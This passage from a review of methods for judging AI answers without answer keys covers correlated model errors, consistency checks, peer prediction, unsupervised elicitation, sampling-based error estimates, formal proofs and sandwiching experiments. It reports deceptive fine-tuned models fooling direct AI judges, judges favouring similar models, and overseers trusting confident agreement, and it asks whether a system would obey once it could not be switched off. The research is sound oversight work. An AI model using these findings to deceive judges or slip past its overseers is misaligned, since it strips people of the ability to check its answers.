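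A good agreement line can't rule out concept shift either. If parliament changes the tax code, models trained before the change will still give the same answers and agree just as often. The accuracy estimated from the agreement line would then be much too high.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models fine-tuned to answer questions also fell on a single line, even if they started from different base models. The researchers suspect this is because the base models learned from similar text. But similar training text can also lead models to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less informative.

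### What agreement between two models is worth

An overseer can also use agreement to judge individual answers. Suppose two models each get 80% of yes/no questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68%, and when they agree they are right 64/68, or about 94%, of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question and are right only 80% of the time, so the second model adds no information.

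If two models are each right on 80% of the questions and their errors have correlation ρ, both are right on a share 0.64 + 0.16ρ of the questions and both are wrong on a share 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Questions on which they agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

The models agree more often as their errors become more correlated, but each agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An overseer who sees 81% agreement and assumes independent errors would conclude that each model is right 89% of the time. The true figure is 80%, but the overseer could learn this only by checking the models' outputs against correct answers. The toad models also agreed about the present climate, partly because they used the same incomplete records.

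### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection.

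Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. For the two models above it is 0.68, so an observed agreement of 0.808 gives κ = (0.808 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.4. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice. Goel and colleagues found that the most capable models tended to make the most similar mistakes.

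Nine models also judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble each other by being right, but the link remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

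Newer measurements are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

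Average correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions. A standard statistical model based on that figure predicted that all 15 would be wrong on 0.1% of the questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%. Limiting the group to one model per company did not remove the discrepancy.

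*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research reported correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but on other tasks, so the comparison is rough. Some shared error is also unavoidable. If two forecasters rightly give an event a 60% chance, both are off by the same amount whether or not it happens.

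High agreement among models can be mistaken for reliability when nobody compares their answers with human judgments. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with one another was between 0.76 and 0.78, but their agreement with the labels that human experts had settled on was only 0.52 to 0.60.

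### When a majority vote helps

Agreement can still be a good guide to accuracy when most models are right or when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were more accurate in settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Agreement is therefore an easy way for researchers to check whether the task is feasible for a new population.

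*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) found an even closer match between agreement and accuracy on eye-test charts. One model matched the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was correct on 97.0%, while another scored 44.2% and 43.0%. But the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so on a chart whose symbols all pointed right, they could agree on the correct answer without reading the chart.

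*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. This measure detected wrong answers on a broad exam with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It can catch errors that the first model makes confidently, unless the second model makes the same errors.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a group of models chose among twelve solutions written by another model. On AIME, a maths contest, their consensus choice was correct whenever the twelve included a correct solution. A vote did much worse in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong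 option 87% of the time.

The form of the answers probably explains some of this difference. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that make unrelated mistakes rarely arrive at the same number. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, one of which may be a common misconception, so models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Adding models does not necessarily eliminate these shared errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proved that if every pair of models has the same error correlation, the error of the combined answer can stay above zero however many models are added.

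### Contradictions reveal errors

A model's answers can provide evidence of its errors even when nobody can judge any of them individually. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for sets of answers that cannot all be right. A strong chess program gave opposing evaluations to two boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would get better and then worse, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

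The bail case depends on both logic and the assumption that a worse record should never help a defendant. Most people would accept that assumption, but other legal principles are less clear, and failing a check based on a disputed principle doesn't prove an error.

Consistency checks give a minimum error rate but no maximum. Suppose an overseer asks 100 yes/no questions, each in two equivalent forms, and the model contradicts itself on 12 of them. At least 12 of its 200 answers must be wrong, a minimum of 6%. The answers in the other 88 pairs could all be right or all be wrong. Probability estimates can be checked the same way. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, the two estimates add up to 120%, so at least one of them is off by 10 points or more. A model that gives every event a 50% chance would pass this check, even though its estimates don't distinguish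 likely events from unlikely ones.

Training a model to pass the checks also makes them less informative, because the model could remove each contradiction by correcting the wrong answer or by changing the right answer to match the wrong one.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards people for answers that help predict what others will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models and explains the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The answer is four, because going round the larger circle adds a turn, but most people say three, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anybody will say four. A person who cannot solve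 the puzzle can therefore identify the better solver from how well each predicts the other's answer.

In the version for language models, a separate model called the expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert has read, called the source, is rewarded with

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

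If reading the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The models take turns as source and target, and no step requires the correct answer.

The guarantee concerns incentives. If all the models have the same background beliefs, lying does not raise a model's expected reward while the others are honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues proved an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are many models and many experts from the same varied population. Neither result covers a group of models that lie together.

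In one training test, a model with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained to favour answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. In other tests, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times.

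Larger experts did worse, as the correlations between scores and correct answers show.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, while the scores vary continuously. When results were averaged by subject, the correlation for peer prediction was about 0.5. Qiu and colleagues say small experts have an advantage because a weak expert has to rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer does more damage to the expert's prediction and lowers the source's score more. They suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers. This brings back the problem of extrapolation, because the best expert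 for those questions may be a poor one for others.

The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one model lied, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three did. The scoring was more resistant to deception with a smaller expert.

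Even if it works perfectly, peer prediction rewards models for answering honestly, whether or not they are right. If every model wrongly believes that the small circle turns three times, "three" is an honest answer and helps predict the other models' answers. The puzzle once appeared on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and its author got the answer wrong.

### Getting answers out of a model without labels

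A pretrained language model may have learned to tell true statements from false ones, and unsupervised elicitation methods try to bring out this ability when nobody can supply labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for true/false labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. For example, the label of one worked solution should be easy to predict from the labels of the others. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels matched fine-tuning on correct labels for small training sets.

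*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the success to a preference for simple answers, where simpler answers are those to which the pretrained model assigns higher probability. This is like preferring a straight line through four points to a more complicated curve. The preference often works, but it depends on whether what the model learned in pretraining fits the new questions.

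The method's original evaluation also included a task designed to make it fail. A poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun, and the model had to pick the better poem from each pair. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in what a model has learned about good poetry would lead it to that rule.

In practice, the more serious problem is that the labels can be coherent but track the wrong concept. Contrast-consistent search, an older method, uses the model's internal activity when a statement is followed by "true" and by "false", and looks for a direction in that activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A direction that tracks truth meets this condition, but so does one that tracks agreement with a professor mentioned in the prompt.

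Canavan and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested for such failures. Their full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), gives results for two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The team first gave the models pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and told them that a professor favoured one of the two, which the team had picked at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in a different tense changed accuracy by less than 2. The team thinks the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more conspicuous to the model.

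The next test used politicians' statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, all but one type of method gave labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception combined many directions in the model's activity, but it failed on a similar test with online comments.

Detecting rare misconduct poses a different problem because nearly all available examples are harmless. The team trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, and tested whether they could recognise malicious ones. No method that relied on these examples had an AUC above 0.75. A classifier trained only on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but 0.67 with the smaller one.

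For the mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the team measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the maths. A share of 50% means the method was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. The share was below 60% for every method, including some that separated right from wrong maths solutions with an AUC above 0.8. One method that repeatedly reused its own labels ended up classifying every liberal opinion as correct.

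Some of these results overstate the accuracy of the unsupervised methods. Contrast-consistent search can find a direction that separates true from false statements, but it doesn't identify which end is true. The researchers used the correct answers to choose the better orientation, which nobody could do for questions without any verified answers.

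## Buying small amounts of truth

A few verified answers would show which of the two groups found by contrast-consistent search contains the true statements. In a new region, they are also the only way to test the assumptions behind estimates based on agreement and confidence. Such answers are often available, but each takes a lot of work. An expert can spend a day on one claim, or a laboratory can make and test one protein. The practical problem is how to learn the most from a few answers.

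### A random sample of claims

Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 claims in a field where nobody has tested it. An overseer draws 100 of them at random and pays experts to check each one thoroughly. The share of wrong claims in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all 10,000, meaning that estimates from many repeated draws would average out to the true rate. This holds for any kind of system, however little the claims resemble its training data, and even under concept shift. Random sampling does not need the assumptions that blocked tests, novelty scores and reweighting rely on. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that even the two sides in the dispute over spatial blocks agree that random sampling is the ideal test.

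If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that 100 random claims contain no error is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%.

If the experts find no errors in 100 claims, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. For n checks that find no errors, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, which gives 1% for 300 checks and 0.1% for 3,000. The total number of claims hardly matters, since 100 claims drawn from ten million are about as informative as 100 drawn from 10,000.

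Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of expert time. If each check takes an expert a day, 3,000 checks take more than 13 working years. To know that fewer than one claim in a million is dangerously wrong, someone would have to check about three million claims without finding a dangerous error.

The overseer can spend more effort where errors seem likely, provided every claim has a known chance of selection. Suppose a novelty score marks 1,000 of the 10,000 claims as unusual, and experts check 100 unusual and 100 ordinary ones. They find 20 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. The estimated overall error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. Pooling the two samples would give 22/200, or 11%, because it counts the unusual claims as half of the total. If the novelty score is a poor guide to error, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

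The guarantee fails if experts cannot judge some of the claims they sample. Of the 144 Stack Exchange answers that passed Nie and colleagues' automatic checks, human judges found 10 correct and left 53 without a verdict. The share of correct answers could therefore be anywhere from 7% (10/144) to 44% (63/144). Leaving out the 53 gives 11%, but this assumes that the ungraded answers are correct as often as the graded ones.

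A sample also describes only the list of claims it came from. It gives no guarantee about the claims the system will make next year, and it doesn't identify which of the 9,900 unchecked claims are wrong.

### Combining expert checks with an automatic grader

Automatic graders are cheap but make mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs a grader on every claim and uses the expert checks to correct for its mistakes. Let f be 1 if the grader marks a claim as wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the expert's verdict on the same scale. The estimated error rate is

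(average of f over the unchecked claims) + (average of y − f over the checked claims).

The first term is the grader's estimate, and the second measures how far off the grader is. Because the checked claims are a random sample, the grader's average bias is the same in both terms and cancels out.

For example, suppose the grader marks 12% of the unchecked claims as wrong. Experts check 200 random claims, of which the grader had marked 20. They find that 18 of those 20 are wrong and that the grader missed another 14. That makes 32 errors, 12 more than the grader marked, so the estimate is 12% + 12/200 = 18%. The expert checks alone give 32/200, or 16%. The combined estimate is higher because the sample happened to contain a smaller share of marked claims than the rest, 10% instead of 12%.

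Adding the grader lowers the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) from 2.6 percentage points with expert checks alone to about 2.0. Without the grader, the overseer would have needed about 340 checks to reach the same precision.

Shared mistakes do much less damage here than in a vote among models. If the grader has the same blind spots as the system and accepts every claim, f is always 0 and the formula gives the ordinary random-sample estimate, so the overseer gains nothing but is not misled. A grader that marks claims at random can make the estimate noisier, so later versions of the method multiply f by a weight that falls to zero if the grader is useless.

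The method still requires the experts to check randomly drawn claims. If they checked only the claims that the grader marked, they would see most of the known errors but never the 14 it missed. Those 14 correspond to about 700 missed errors across all 10,000 claims.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Yin and colleagues show how to estimate a model's accuracy from partial judgments. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease but not name the illness.

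Take multiple-choice questions with K options. For each question, an expert rules out one wrong option, and every wrong option is equally likely to be the one. If the model's answer is right, it can't match the ruled-out option. If the answer is wrong, it matches with probability 1/(K − 1), because it is one of K − 1 wrong options. For a model with accuracy A, the expected share of matches m is therefore

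m = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)m.

If the questions have four options and the model's answer matches the ruled-out option on 20 of 300 questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 20/300 = 80%. Its answer differs from the ruled-out option on 93% of questions, but that figure is far too high as an estimate of accuracy because wrong answers usually differ from that option too.

Ruling out one option gives less information than a full answer. Estimating accuracy as precisely as one full answer would allow takes 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the model's accuracy. That is 3.5 for the model in the example and 71 for a model that gets 20% right on questions with 16 options.

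The formula depends on choosing the option at random, so Yin and colleagues pick one of the K specialists at random for each question and ask only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. With four options, 400 queries give about 100 yes replies, which each supply the full answer, and 300 no replies, which each rule out one option. For a model that is right 80% of the time, weighting the estimates from the yes and no replies by their precision gives a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 from the full answers alone.

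If experts choose which option to rule out, the accuracy estimate can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose the model gets 60 of the 300 questions wrong, so its true accuracy is 80%. If the experts always reject the most tempting wrong option, and the model picked it in half of its errors, there are 30 matches and the estimate is 70%. If they always reject an absurd option that the model never picks, there are no matches and the estimate is 100%.

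Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard exams, using small OpenAI models. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimated accuracy, in percent, over three runs.

| Exam | Full answer key | Ruled-out options only | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0 | 77.0 ± 12.5 | 78.0 ± 1.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7 | 92.7 ± 1.5 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.5 | 59.2 ± 3.8 | 65.1 ± 1.4 |
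| MATH (multiple choice) | 44.2 | 48.4 ± 10.8 | 44.9 ± 3.8 |

The middle column used 300 ruled-out options per run, or 120 for GPQA. The averages were close to the truth, but single runs could be far off, especially on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. The combined estimate used many more labels. It was off on GPQA mainly because the estimate from the full answers in its small samples was also too high, at 64.2%.

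In a harder test, a model assigned each Japanese financial report to one of 16 industries. With the original 496 reports, the accuracy estimate from ruled-out industries had a standard error of about 16 percentage points, making it nearly useless for a model that was around 20% accurate. With 3,269 reports, the standard error fell to about 6 points.

In all these tests, the team generated the ruled-out options from the answer key, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliable real specialists are. The formula would multiply any mistakes by specialists by K − 1. If 2% of the ruled-out options in the four-option example were actually correct, the estimate would fall from 80% to about 76%.

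The same signal can guide the design of AI systems. The team used a program to search for good combinations of model calls, scoring each combination by ruled-out options instead of correct answers. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

### Answers that nobody has refuted

Many of the most valuable claims are long arguments, not choices among K options. Confirming one specific mistake in a fifty-page proof can be much easier than confirming that the whole proof is sound. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test on this difference in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They count an answer as correct if no critic can point out a checkable error in it, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow.

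Eight language models each wrote and answered one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, 352 questions in all. A question entered the test only if its author's answer survived criticism from the other seven models. Those models then tried to answer it, and the author either accepted each answer or identified a specific flaw. After a short debate, the uninvolved models voted on whether the flaw was real. If the vote was not unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

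This arrangement saves people a lot of work. The models made 2,464 question-and-answer pairs, but people had to settle only 61 disputes in the main experiment. People worked for about 90 hours. If that covers all 186 disputes they judged, including those from trial runs, each took about half an hour.

The resulting ranking of the models was similar to their rankings on three recent maths contests, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. It also changed very little when a weak model replaced the people as final judge, but 61 disputes could hardly have reordered eight models. A comparison with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, provides better evidence. By GPT-5.4's verdicts, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but judged critiques correctly 95% of the time.

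If sound judges uphold a critique, the answer is wrong, but if an answer survives critique, we know only that these critics found no error within their budget. The same record of critiques can therefore fit very different error rates. Suppose critics find a real error in 2% of a system's answers. If 2.5% of the answers were wrong, the critics caught most of the errors, and about 0.5% of the surviving answers are wrong. If 10% were wrong, the critics caught only a fifth of the errors, and about 8% of the surviving answers are wrong.

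Marro and colleagues looked for such leftover errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged that the answers in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Contradictions appeared in at least 14% of the pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but in no more than 0.4% of pairs from the four strongest models. The team takes this as a sign that fewer errors slip through as models improve. It could also mean that strong models make the same mistakes, since two answers with the same error don't contradict each other.

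Planting known errors can measure how many a critic catches. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT a chemistry student's results with one of five faults inserted. Asked only to evaluate the results, it found three of the five. It found the other two when told that a teaching assistant had noticed something wrong. It also raised speculative doubts about the version without a fault. Five cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. A more direct check is to have experts fully verify a random sample of the surviving answers.

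### Proofs that a computer can check

Some claims come with evidence that settles them, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians can get similar certainty for long proofs by writing them in the language of a proof checker such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows logically from earlier ones.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate solution even slightly better than the standard methods provide is NP-hard, meaning as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 results published with it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz,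 who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. Reviewers might have needed months to check the proof line by line, but it came with a Lean version, which Lean's kernel could check without anyone following the argument.

Marro and colleagues doubt that formal proof can solve the general problem. They argue that if people can read an AI-written formal proof, they could have checked it informally, and that if it is too long to read, they have to trust the AI that wrote it. The second half is mistaken because people have to trust the kernel rather than the AI, and the kernel is much shorter than the proofs it checks and works the same way whoever wrote them. A second, independent kernel also checked the proofs of the ten August 2026 results announced in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

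Marro and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that the formal statement itself may be wrong. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to require that the second number be prime. The formal statement would then mean only that every such number is a prime plus some other number. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, because any even number n above 2 equals 2 + (n − 2), but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproven.

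A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement in the August results matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but this takes far less reading than going through the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's files name twelve main theorems, so a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But each statement uses definitions, and an error in one can change the meaning of a statement that looks right.

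A proof can differ from its announcement in the same way. OpenAI's published proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, covers less than the company first announced, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Later in October, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow algorithms for certain logic problems must be. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, says that people have to read the formal statement in the disproof's Lean version to know exactly what the machine has checked.

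Formal proof used to be too slow for most research. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, reports that it historically took 40 hours of work per textbook page, while the formal check of the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours. OpenAI still had not formalised all 372 of its October results. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results in computer science and related fields, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

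### Designs tested in the laboratory

A laboratory can make a new protein and measure whether it binds to its target, which no proof can show. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported such a test. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and computer code to design small proteins to bind to five target proteins, and OpenAI's partner Onava tested the designs.

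Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their targets, or 10.9%. If the 322 were a random sample of similar designs for the same targets, the 95% range would run from about 8% to 15%. But the targets differed greatly. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the successes by target:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
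| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

More than half of the successes came from one of the five targets, so the average is a poor predictor of results on a sixth. Results from the publisher's five fields were also a poor predictor of results in archaeology.

The 10.9% also reflects the work of specialised biology models, which supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) explains. The success rate across all of GPT-6.2's designs could be lower, and nobody can calculate it from the tested ones. Testing a few randomly chosen rejects would show how much the selection contributed. 凤凰网 also compares the result with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference doesn't establish which system designs proteins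 better.

Changing a known binder worked much more often than designing a new one. When the models rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences bound. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies still bound. These tasks start from proteins that already work, so they are much closer to verified cases. An overall success rate for "protein design" would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the testers included.

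A laboratory result can also be correct without establishing the claim people care about. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug. As oaoage notes, researchers still have to test whether the proteins bind only to the intended target, remain stable, have the desired effect and are safe. Each test costs more than the last, and the final ones require patients.

### Cost, coverage and the claims left over

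These methods answer different questions. Some give an average for a whole set of claims, and others settle one claim at a time.

| Method | Main cost | Result | Works only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | A full expert check of each sampled claim | Error rate of the whole set | Experts can judge every claim they draw |
| Prediction-powered inference | Fewer full checks, plus an automatic grader | The same rate | The same, with the checked claims drawn at random |
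| Ruled-out options | One yes-or-no reply from a specialist per question, but many questions | Average accuracy | The questions are multiple choice and chance picks the option |
| Critique | AI critics, plus about half an hour of human time per dispute | A list of proven errors | Errors leave evidence that people can check |
| Formal proof | Translation into Lean and a careful reading of the statement | A verdict on one theorem | The claim has an exact mathematical form |
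| Laboratory test | Making and measuring each design | A measurement of one design | The test is safe and affordable |

Combining these methods can make a limited budget cover more outputs. An overseer of an AI mathematician could require formal proofs wherever possible, have critics look for flaws in the remaining arguments, and ask experts to check a random sample of the arguments that survive. The experts would then estimate an error rate only for the arguments that the earlier checks could not settle.

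Some claims are beyond the reach of all six. Nobody can check today where cane toads will live if Australia warms by 5.4 °C. A proof could show that the forecast follows from a model's equations, but not that those equations correctly predict where the toads will live. Forecasting contests check claims about the future by waiting for the outcome, but a decision about where to fight the toads can't wait until the end of the century. Waiting also can't show what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected.

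Other claims are dangerous to test. An AI developer may want to know whether a system would still follow instructions if it controlled a power grid and no one could switch the system off. Experts can't infer the answer from how the system behaves under supervision, the question has no exact mathematical form, and running the experiment would require giving the system control of the grid.

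## Testing the overseer where answers are known

When nobody can write the proof or run the experiment, people have to rely on an overseer, which estimates whether an AI system's answer is right. People develop the overseer on questions with known answers, then use it on questions without them, where it can fail even if it did well during development. Researchers can test for this by holding back some known answers during development and then comparing the overseer's judgements with them.

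### Sandwiching

The main test of this kind is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into an experiment. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The full version has four steps.

1. Non-experts use the oversight method to get reliable answers from the model. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
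2. They stop when they are convinced that the model performs well enough.
3. Experts grade the result and compare it with what they achieve when they supervise the model themselves.
4. The researchers revise the method and repeat the first three steps, until they can say whether any version works, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are.

The goal is a method that succeeds on the first attempt without step 3, because no expert will be able to grade the work of a system that surpasses every expert.

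Sandwiching tests an overseer on questions that experts can answer and the overseer can't. It works like block cross-validation, with those questions as the held-out block. It has the same kind of limit as a split of survey records, because it can't include questions that the best experts cannot grade.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. Others came from QuALITY and asked about stories of around 5,000 words, with only five minutes allowed for each question.

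| | Exam questions (% correct) | Timed reading (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The teams clearly beat both the people alone and the model alone. But the experiment was small, with four participants per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers had left out a fifth participant from each group who beat the model unaided and so no longer counted as a non-expert. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would never see. This probably made little difference, because accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

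High confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the researchers combined the participants' votes on the exam questions, the group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. An overseer who accepted all 84 answers because of the group's 99% confidence would have expected about one error but accepted 16.

### Deferring to the model

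In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to find out how the participants had done so well. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

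A rough calculation suggests that this rule could produce the whole gain without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. With four options per question, participants who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%, which matches their unaided result. If they instead copy the model on the questions they don't know, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%, almost exactly what the teams achieved.

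The rule would stop helping on questions beyond human knowledge, because people would know none of the answers and would accept every answer the model gave. The team would then be only as accurate as the model alone.

The transcripts do not prove that participants used this rule, because harder questions also lead to longer conversations. The timed reading task showed no such pattern. Participants in that task asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them, so they could check a claim without already knowing the answer. This method is more likely to work on harder questions, but only where the evidence is as easy to look up as a sentence in a story.

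### Research that confirmed wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. They used two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language) so that participants would rarely know the answer.

In the first, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of every four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. Those who only chatted with the model got 69% of the questions right, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had also read the arguments got 73%, not significantly different from the model.

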